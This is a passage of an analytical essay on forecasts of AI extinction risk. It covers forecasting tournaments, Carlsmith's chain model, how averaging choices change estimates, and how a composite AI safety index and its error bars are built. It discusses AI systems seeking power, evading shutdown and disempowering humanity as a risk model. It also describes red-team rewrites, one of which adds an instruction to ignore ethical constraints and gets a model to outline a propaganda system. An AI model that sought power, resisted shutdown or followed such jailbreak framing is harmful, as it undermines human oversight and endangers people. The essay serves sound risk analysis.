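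Gowers also sorts the debate into layers, starting with the arguments that first come to mind, then the standard rejoinders, then the answers to those, and so on. In January 2025 Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, but now counts this among the arguments that make better-read people roll their eyes. A forecaster who has never met the standard rejoinders might put the probability of extinction at 1%, and so might one who has answered them all.

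Gold's complaint is mainly about labeling, and forecasters could address it by saying plainly that a figure is a judgment and explaining its basis, as Hinton partly did. Harford's complaint is harder to address because labeling a number as a judgment does not make it useful.

### What ten safe years would show

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 0.1%, and ten years pass without extinction. The first gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.999. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence favors the second forecaster by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. An observer who began with equal confidence in the two would raise their confidence in the second from 50% to 0.999/(0.999 + 0.9), or about 53%.

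The result depends heavily on how extreme the higher forecast was.

| Higher forecast for the decade | Factor by which ten safe years favor the 0.1% forecaster | Observer's confidence in the 0.1% forecaster, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 50.2% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 53% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 57% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% |

A decade without extinction would therefore be strong evidence against a forecast of 95%, but only weak evidence against one of 10%. The 10% forecaster would get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01. If the two forecasters repeated their figures every decade, the observer would need 29 safe decades to become 95% confident in the lower figure.

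Extinction would favor the 10% forecaster by 100 to one, but nobody would be left to update on it. This is a reason to give even the factor of 1.11 less weight, as with Tegmark and Bostrom's point about colliders.

A safe decade is also ambiguous evidence, because survival does not show that the warnings were wrong if they led governments to restrict AI. Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating which policies they assume. For example, a chart from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reprinted by Scribner, gives experts' estimates of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 "under the current business path". The highest estimate is 21.5%, for harm from dangerous AI capabilities.

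### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can test people who forecast human extinction by scoring them on other questions that will be answered sooner. They can also ask for conditional forecasts, in which a person states now how their estimate would change if some event happened. The largest attempt of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022.

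The tournament's 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate and pandemics, and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The organizers therefore rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Participants answered questions in four stages and discussed their reasoning with each other.

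For AI, they gave separate forecasts for extinction and for a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast, by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe due to AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction due to AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The often-quoted figure of 0.38% is correct as the superforecasters' median, but attributing it to the whole tournament ignores the other groups. The AI experts' median was eight times as high. Shendruk reports that general experts on existential risk had the highest median of any group, 4.75%, and that individual forecasts within nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%.

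The organizers had hoped that the groups would learn from each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. They find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought and had little fear of being embarrassed by events. In support of the second explanation, they observe that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range but not short-range forecasts, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between long-range and short-range forecasts would also appear if those people sincerely expected the danger to come late, so it is weak evidence of bias.

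### Two months between skeptics and worried experts

Some readers blamed the stalemate on shallow engagement, because participants had many other questions to answer and some had barely encountered the arguments about AI. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that worked only on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

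The team recruited eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The team expected the concerned participants to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's position.

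They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term included both extinction and an unrecoverable collapse, defined as a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years.

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
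| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The familiar medians of 0.1% for skeptics and 25% for concerned participants are from the start of the project. By the end, they were 0.12% and 20%. These figures compare 22 people whom the team picked because they disagreed, so they cannot show how far apart skeptics and worried experts are in general. The medians also make the two groups look more separate than they were. At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

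Persuasion explained little of the change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the response of governments and the public after GPT-4's release, rather than anything the skeptics had told them. Yet the groups summarized each other's arguments well, which is evidence that they understood one another.

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 questions that might explain the gap, most of which would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The skeptics expected to worry more if the answer was yes, and the concerned group expected to worry less if it was no. But learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about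 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful question with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. This participant thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would lower the risk estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. These answers are consistent with the initial estimate, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. In 2030, observers can check whether the event happened and whether the participant's estimate changed as predicted, but they still will not know whether 29.7% was a good estimate.

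The groups were divided mostly by their starting assumptions rather than by near-term facts. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The two medians rest partly on these assumptions, which readers cannot infer from the figures 0.12% and 20%.

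### How far a forecasting record carries over

By 2025, enough of the tournament's early questions had answers to score the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On that result alone, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally would now give the experts 79% of the weight, a much larger shift than a safe decade could produce. Across four AI tests, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

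On the other three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, language models scored much higher than the forecasters had expected. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores the models reached, and superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts were further off on hydrogen, so their lead on AI may not reflect better judgment in general. Another AI question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 the existence of artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas. Superforecasters put this at 1% and experts at 9%.

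The AI results don't show that the superforecasters' 0.38% is also too low. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes a similar inference from the track record of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks fears of extinction are overblown. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could soon do this. Pinker's mistake is stronger evidence against his view of the pace of AI than against his separate argument that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can gain only through observation and experiment.

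The adversarial collaboration helps show how much the pace of AI progress matters. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned, so faster progress would not change those forecasts much. But the median date by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. If the skeptics have underestimated the pace of AI progress in general, some of them should move that date earlier and raise their estimate of the risk by 2100. How much they should raise it depends on whether such an AI would want to kill people, whether it could, and how society would respond, and no benchmark has tested their judgment on those questions.

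So far there is no direct evidence that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to forecasts of long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. This was a weak test, because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed little in accuracy and few of the 38 questions concerned AI. Experts were no more accurate in their own fields than superforecasters, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Such a rule does well when trends continue but would miss a break in the trend, such as extinction.

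The long time span of these forecasts is another problem. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting skill concerns political questions that resolve within two years. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and a forecast to 2100 covers a period more than a hundred times as long.

Forecasts of harm from AI are more relevant to extinction risk than forecasts of AI performance on mathematics tests. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. These systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The smaller disasters may happen soon enough to score the forecasts. Whether good scores on those would justify trusting the forecasts of larger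 disasters depends on whether the causes are similar. For example, forecasters could learn a lot about fraud and industrial accidents without learning whether an AI system would try to seize control.

### What one percentage hides

People who quote these figures side by side are often comparing different events.

| Source of the figure | Probability | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
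| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | a catastrophic outcome | none |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | extinction due to AI | 2100 |
| Median concerned participant, 2023 | 20% | extinction or unrecoverable collapse due to AI | 2100 |

The second row comes from *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Shendruk's table lists Amodei's range as a probability of extinction, but Scribner describes it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. Scribner explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Benthall (2026) uses a phrase from the AI researcher Samuel Marks as the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction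 (or similarly bad outcomes)* and asks which outcomes count as similarly bad.

Deadlines can also shift when people cite an estimate. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI wipes out humanity. Pinker notes that Alexander has given no dates, then attaches the year 2027, from a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In the passage Pinker quotes from that scenario, however, the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

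The adversarial collaboration shows how much the wording can matter, because the same 22 people answered several versions of the question. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 ended up about 170 times the skeptical group's. The medians for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100, were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. When the question covered the next thousand years and also counted a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%, which a headline could have reported as near agreement.

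A list of similar figures can also look like more evidence than it is. Many people who worry about AI have read the same books and talk to each other, and skeptics share assumptions too. Suppose n people make equally uncertain estimates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would. With eleven people and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.8. With a thousand people it is still only 2. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of extinction, so 0.5 is an illustration.

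Pooling hunches can still improve accuracy, so Shendruk's claim that it achieves nothing is too strong. In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual forecast on the questions with known answers, because individual errors partly canceled out. Pooling could not correct the forecasts on the AI questions, because both groups had erred in the same direction. If either the worried experts or the skeptics share a mistake about extinction, surveying more of them will not remove it.

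A single percentage can also be the same for an assessor with no evidence and one with balanced evidence. Assessors can show the difference by using evidence theory to report Belief and Plausibility.

Rounding removes still more information. Hubinger's ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and the "more than" is easy to drop, as the Irish Times headline did. A newspaper that printed whole percentages would report the superforecasters' 0.38% as zero, although applied to the world's population it is an expected loss of about 31 million lives. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration began with forecasts that differed by a factor of 30 million, so their average depends on the method. During the project their median rose by a fifth while their mean fell by about a seventh, so a reporter could truthfully have written that they had become more worried or less worried, depending on which average the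 reporter used.

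## Multiplying uncertain steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the best-known estimate of AI risk that multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, as the reactor engineers did with their event trees. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates simulated a similar chain and got a headline figure of about 1.6%, lower than the estimates of almost everyone in Bates's own survey. Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much, but the argument over how Bates reached 1.6% applies to any estimate that multiplies uncertain numbers.

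### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith asked how likely it was that AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. For that to happen, six things had to be true:

1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand their strategic position and have advanced abilities.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
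4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so multiplying them is valid even if the events are dependent. The estimates can still have correlated errors, where whatever makes one too low also makes the others too low.

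Carlsmith's figures multiplied to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10%, but Bates couldn't find a published account of which steps had changed.

### How 42 people's answers became 1.6%

Bates wanted a distribution for each step instead of a single number. There were no past cases to draw on, so Bates surveyed readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Of the 42 who replied, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that someone had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), and added a step to exclude disasters that people had ordered an AI to cause.

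| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All 42 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems much harder to build than unsafe ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately orders a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
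| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

When Bates asked directly for the overall risk, the averages were 23.2% for everyone and 39.1% for the experts.

Bates took the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of aliens. For each of the six steps separately, a computer picked one person's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, about 5% were 50% or higher, and the mean was 9.65%.

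The headline figure of 1.6% was a different average, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Averaging n results this way means multiplying their odds together, taking the nth root and converting the answer back to a probability.

Bates explained the low figure by pointing out that high and low answers do not cancel in a product. Six steps at 60% each multiply to about 5%. If one step falls to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only increases it to 1.3%.

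This explains why so many results were low, but the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% also depended on the kind of average used. The step figures in the table are geometric means of odds. When a reader asked for ordinary averages at each step, Bates found that they multiplied to 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's mean of 9.65%, so adding the uncertainty barely changed the result. Compared with ordinary averages, the geometric mean of odds gave a figure about twice as high before the simulation and about a sixth as high after it.

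The headline estimate also depended on a minority of respondents. Only ten of the 42 gave any answer below 10%. Another reader suggested dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and when Bates did so, the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Bates had written the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk at 15% and had said that a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans. The essay's 1.6% was below that threshold, but its 9.65% was well above it. The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in another contest, although Schukraft cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

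### A chain of three steps

A shorter chain shows how the averages differ. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the steps are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations of these probabilities.

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
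| Three | 1 | 72.9% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, the same result an analyst would get by assigning each step a 50% probability and multiplying. But in half of the combinations, the risk is 0.9% or less. Someone could truthfully report either "a one-in-eight chance of disaster" or "an even chance that the risk is below 1%".

Now suppose that all three steps depend on one unknown fact, so that their probabilities are either all 10% or all 90%. The risk is then either 0.1% or 72.9%, and the mean rises to 36.5%.

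| | Independent steps | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Median (midpoint of the two middle values) | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 4.9% |

The figures range from 3.2% to 36.5%, even though each step's distribution stays the same. Making one of the independent steps certain to occur would only double the mean, to 25%.

The increase in the mean comes from covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

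E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E stands for the mean. In the example, two independent steps have a covariance of zero and a mean product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a shared cause, the covariance is 0.16 and the mean product is 0.41. The third step widens the gap further.

Steps in an AI risk estimate can share causes. For example, if AI turns out more powerful than expected, companies may be keener to use it and people may be less able to stop it. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) finds a related effect in a model that treats humanity's protections as a series of layers. In that model, for someone who has no idea how strong each layer is, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first seems.

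Bates's survey also shows the effect. The simulation combined different people's answers, which broke any link between one person's answers to different steps. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean was 17.3%, compared with 9.65% in the simulation, and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%, compared with 1.6%. The comparison is slightly rough because some people skipped questions. Depending on how the answers are combined and averaged, the same survey can yield 1.6% or 17.3%, nearly an eleven-fold difference. By comparison, raising the most doubtful step in the table from 57% to 100% would multiply the product by only 1.75.

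### Objections and replies

Bates published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers objected that it treated disagreement between people as if it were each person's own uncertainty. One reader imagined two respondents who both put the chance of survival at 50%. The first is sure that survival depends on something like a fair coin toss. The second thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance. Only the second believes we may live in a low-risk world, but the survey asked for one number per step, so it would record the same answer for both. The simulation therefore cannot establish Bates's claim that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates conceded that the result described what the respondents believed, and would be wrong if they were wrong as a group.

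Another reader described one expert who gives a probability of 10% for each of six steps and another who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer picks each step's probability from either expert at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most runs include several of the first expert's answers. But experts who differ this much probably have different views of the whole subject, so if the first is wrong about one step, they are probably wrong about the others too.

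Bates called this the strongest argument against the method and replied with a table of correlations between the survey answers. There were more correlations than chance would explain, but most involved the step about how hard safe systems are to build. Bates thought the remaining error, perhaps a factor of two, was tolerable when estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude.

Bates also defended the geometric mean of odds for the two experts, which is 0.4%. A simple average of their estimates would hardly change if the first expert had said 1% instead of one in a million. But that small change is reasonable for a reader who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right, because there is still an even chance that the risk is 94%.

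Other readers objected that Bates had kept the structure of the model fixed. In Carlsmith's chain, a catastrophe happens only if every step does. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had argued that many things must all go right for humanity to survive. Suppose three things must go right, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The earlier table then gives the chance of survival, so in half of the combinations the risk of catastrophe is at least 99.1%. In this model, uncertainty about each step raises the median risk instead of lowering it. The reader who pressed this objection thought a survey based on such a model would probably overestimate the risk, just as Bates's had probably underestimated it.

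Bates agreed that structural uncertainty mattered but said it needed its own essay. Carlsmith's was the only model with probabilities that Bates could find, and Bates thought critics who preferred another structure should publish one with numbers. A four-step version of the six-step chain gave nearly the same geometric mean. This was a limited test because the shorter chain still required every step to happen.

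Bates later built a model in which researchers might learn to make AI safe before a catastrophe occurred. With each step's probability fixed at its mean, the estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Changing a model's structure can therefore lower the estimate as well as raise it.

### Which average answers which question

Suppose 8,000 factories each face the risk from the three-step example, with independent steps. There are 1,000 factories for each of the eight combinations, so the expected number of disasters is 1 + 27 + 243 + 729 = 1,000, or one for every eight factories. An insurer who set premiums using the geometric mean of odds would collect enough to pay for only about 255 of them. The arithmetic mean gives the right premium because, if every disaster causes the same loss, the expected loss is that loss multiplied by the mean probability. Of the 1,000 expected disasters, 729 are at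 the 1,000 factories where all three steps are at 90%, so an analyst who relies on the arithmetic mean should check the high-risk cases most carefully.

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a forum commenter, made the same point with a bet. A player tosses a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The player wins $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, and a player who relied on it would turn down a profitable bet. Bates replied that there was no principled reason to prefer one average for the AI estimate, and that the distribution mattered more than either. But there is a principled reason to use the mean for a bet or an expected loss, and the estimate should have been the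 mean.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* started with Carlsmith's figures and steadily increased the uncertainty about each step. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean fell only slightly. The mean fell because the modelers held each step's median constant; if they had held each step's mean constant, the overall mean would not have changed. The article concludes that the fall in risk is an illusion, since being less sure of the inputs does not make the world safer.

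The median is the right summary for someone who wants to know the level that the risk is equally likely to be above or below. The aliens paper addressed a related question, the chance that there are no other civilizations to find. Bates quotes an example from Scott Alexander in which God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilizations or none. The mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of finding nobody. That chance comes from the low end of the distribution, and ignoring the uncertainty would hide it.

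The geometric mean of odds is useful for pooling forecasts from people who have each considered all the evidence. A forecaster quoted in the discussion knew of two large comparisons in which this method had done better than the mean and the median. The forecaster recommended the ordinary mean for combining models whose assumptions cannot all be true.

Bates was right that some decisions need the whole distribution. In one of Bates's examples, a buyer hears that a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then says the risk is 50% if an electrician named Smith did the wiring and 1% if someone else did. The average is 10% if Smith wired about 18% of such houses.

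Suppose a fire would cost $300,000, and rewiring costs $20,000 and cuts the risk to 1%. Over one year, the expected cost is $30,000 without rewiring and $23,000 with it, so a buyer who knows only the mean should rewire. A buyer who first finds out who did the wiring would rewire only 18% of the time, which lowers the expected cost to about $6,700. The information is therefore worth up to about $16,000, a value that can't be calculated from the 10% mean alone. It is worth this much because Smith either wired the house or didn't, and the buyer can find out which. A spread of opinions among 42 people does not show that there is a similar fact to discover about AI.

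## Safety scores that combine many tests: the Systemic Risk Index

Many published AI safety ratings combine test results, rather than people's guesses about the future as Bates did. A composite index is one score made by weighting and combining several measurements. In September 2026, EuroSafeAI presented the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that gives AI companies and their models letter grades. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They ran 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks on 18 models and sorted the results into four categories of risk from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic came first with a B+ and Mistral last with an F+.

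### From a test item to a letter grade

One item is a request to create an AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused. The index excludes this first answer from the grade because a model may have seen a public test item during training.

Another language model, Hermes 4 70B, then rewords the request and changes its tone. Fixed templates turn it into a "how would one" question and prompt the tested model to reconsider its first answer. Finally, Hermes writes a realistic setting with background documents. In this case, a consultant advising a government asked for the same propaganda system, and Maverick outlined one. Hermes had instructions not to tell the tested model how to behave, but the setting it wrote included an instruction to work without ethical constraints, which makes the test harsher than the original item.

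Some benchmarks are scored against a fixed answer key. For the rest, two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, each apply a written rubric separately. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The published figures are consistent with taking an unweighted average of the tests in each category, then an unweighted average of the four categories.

| Category | Test scores averaged | Anthropic's score |
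|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 2 | 85.7 |
| Cyber offense | 3 | 73.3 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 75.4 |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 59.8 |
| Average of the four | | 73.5 (B+) |

A plain average still involves weights. The loss-of-control score comes from one set of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power, and makes up a quarter of the total, eleven times the share of any single manipulation test. If all 17 scores counted equally, xAI would trail the Chinese company Z.ai by 50.6 to 53.1 instead of narrowly leading it by 59.6 to 59.3.

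Leaving tests out also affects the grade. The dashboard shows three tests that do not count toward it. In one of them, WMDP, a model loses points for knowing hazardous facts about weapons, and every company scored below 10. Emmerson and colleagues left these tests out because they do not reflect the risk being measured. This is reasonable, since a model can know something dangerous without telling it to an attacker. But counting WMDP would lower Anthropic's weapons score to 59.8 and its overall grade to a B.

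The index has fifteen grades, from F− to A+, and the published grades are consistent with equal bands about 6.7 points wide. With those bands, B+ starts at 73.3, and Anthropic's B+ score is 0.2 points above that cutoff.

### How a weight decides a ranking

A slider on the dashboard lets users count a model's capability against it, on the reasoning that a more capable model could do more damage. The formula is

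score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general capability index, and w is a weight from 0 to 1 that the user chooses. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 only lack of capability counts.

Suppose model A has s = 80 and c = 60, while model B has s = 70 and c = 30.

| Weight w | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | A |
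| 0.19 | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 57 | 70 | B |
| 1 | 40 | 70 | B |

Model B's score stays at 70 because its safety score and its lack of capability are both 70. Model A loses its lead once w passes 0.19, although neither model has changed. No measurement could show that 0.1 or 0.5 is the right weight.

The formula also differs from an expected-harm calculation. If model A passed every test, its safety score would be 100, but its overall score at w = 0.5 would be only 63, still below model B's. In an expected-harm calculation, a model that never misbehaves adds no harm from misbehavior, however capable it is. One alternative is to keep the capability and safety measurements separate. The European Commission's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that uses capability triggers alongside safety benchmarks.

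### Average and worst case

Users can also switch between an average and a worst-case score. The average gives the realistic settings half the weight and the reworded requests the other half. The worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest result across all these versions. Using the worst-case score lowered the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
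|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Gemma and Llama 3.1 have the same average score, but Llama scores 14 points lower in the worst case. An attacker who can rephrase a request needs only one version to work, so the worst-case scores are more relevant to deliberate misuse.

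Part of the fall can come from chance. A model that refuses a harmful request nine times in ten, however the user words it, would average 90% across five versions of each item but refuse all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Its score would fall by 31 points through chance alone. With 20 versions, the worst-case score would be 12%. A worst-case score therefore depends on how many versions the testers try, and a persistent attacker may try more than five. Testers would have to run each version several times to separate bad luck from a real weakness to certain wordings.

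### Checking the graders and the rewritten tests

To check the two AI graders, Emmerson and colleagues had two people score a sample of 96 answers without seeing the AI grades. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 between the two people, 0.78 between GPT-5.6 Luna and the people, and 0.79 between Claude and the people. The AI graders therefore agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other.

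The result is weaker for manipulation, where the AI graders reached 0.66 and 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the two people. The sample had only five answers for loss of control, and Claude refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. The two graders come from the companies whose models finished first and second, and a kappa near 0.8 on fewer than a hundred answers is too imprecise to rule out that they favored their own companies' models by a point or two.

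Rewriting a request can change what it tests, so one person compared 96 rewrites with their originals and judged that 83% kept the same harm. The share was 67% for manipulation requests overall and four out of eight for those that were reworded. If each of an item's three rewrites independently has a 17% chance of changing the harm, 42% of items would have at least one altered version, which could set the item's worst-case score.

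### How to compute an error bar

The items in a benchmark are a sample of those its designers could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate this sampling error. If a model passes a share s of n independent items, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

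The Systemic Risk Index has about 63 items per benchmark. For a model that passes 80% of 63 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/63), or 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 90% and includes scores in four letter grades. If the only loss-of-control test were of this size, its sampling error alone would give a company's total a margin of error of 2.5 points either way. That is about the size of Google's lead over Alibaba (2.6 points) and Meta's lead over DeepSeek (2.3 points). Emmerson and colleagues published no error bars, although Miller notes that Inspect, the software they built on, can calculate them.

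When two models answer the same items, an analyst should compare them item by item, because both models tend to do badly on the same items. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 5 points instead of 7.1. Several versions of one request are not independent items, and treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one from the simple formula.

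The simple formula is also unreliable in small samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred items. A model that passes 63 items out of 63 gets a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail. A Beta distribution gives a more sensible answer. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all pass rates as equally likely, 63 passes give a Beta(64, 1) posterior and a credible interval from 94% to almost 100%.

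### Why an error bar covers only part of the uncertainty

An error bar covers only some of the uncertainty in a score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The error bar for all similar questions needs to be wider, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on similar questions in general. Neither error bar accounts for the chance that the scoring method is wrong or that the questions do not resemble real misuse.

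The scoring method can affect a safety score far more than sampling does. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected 13 models' answers to the prompts from five harm benchmarks, then scored each answer with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. On the prompts from one benchmark, its own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while another rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. They differed because the first scorer counted almost any answer as unsafe, while the second required specific harmful details. Collecting more answers would narrow the error bar around each figure but wouldn't bring the two figures closer together.

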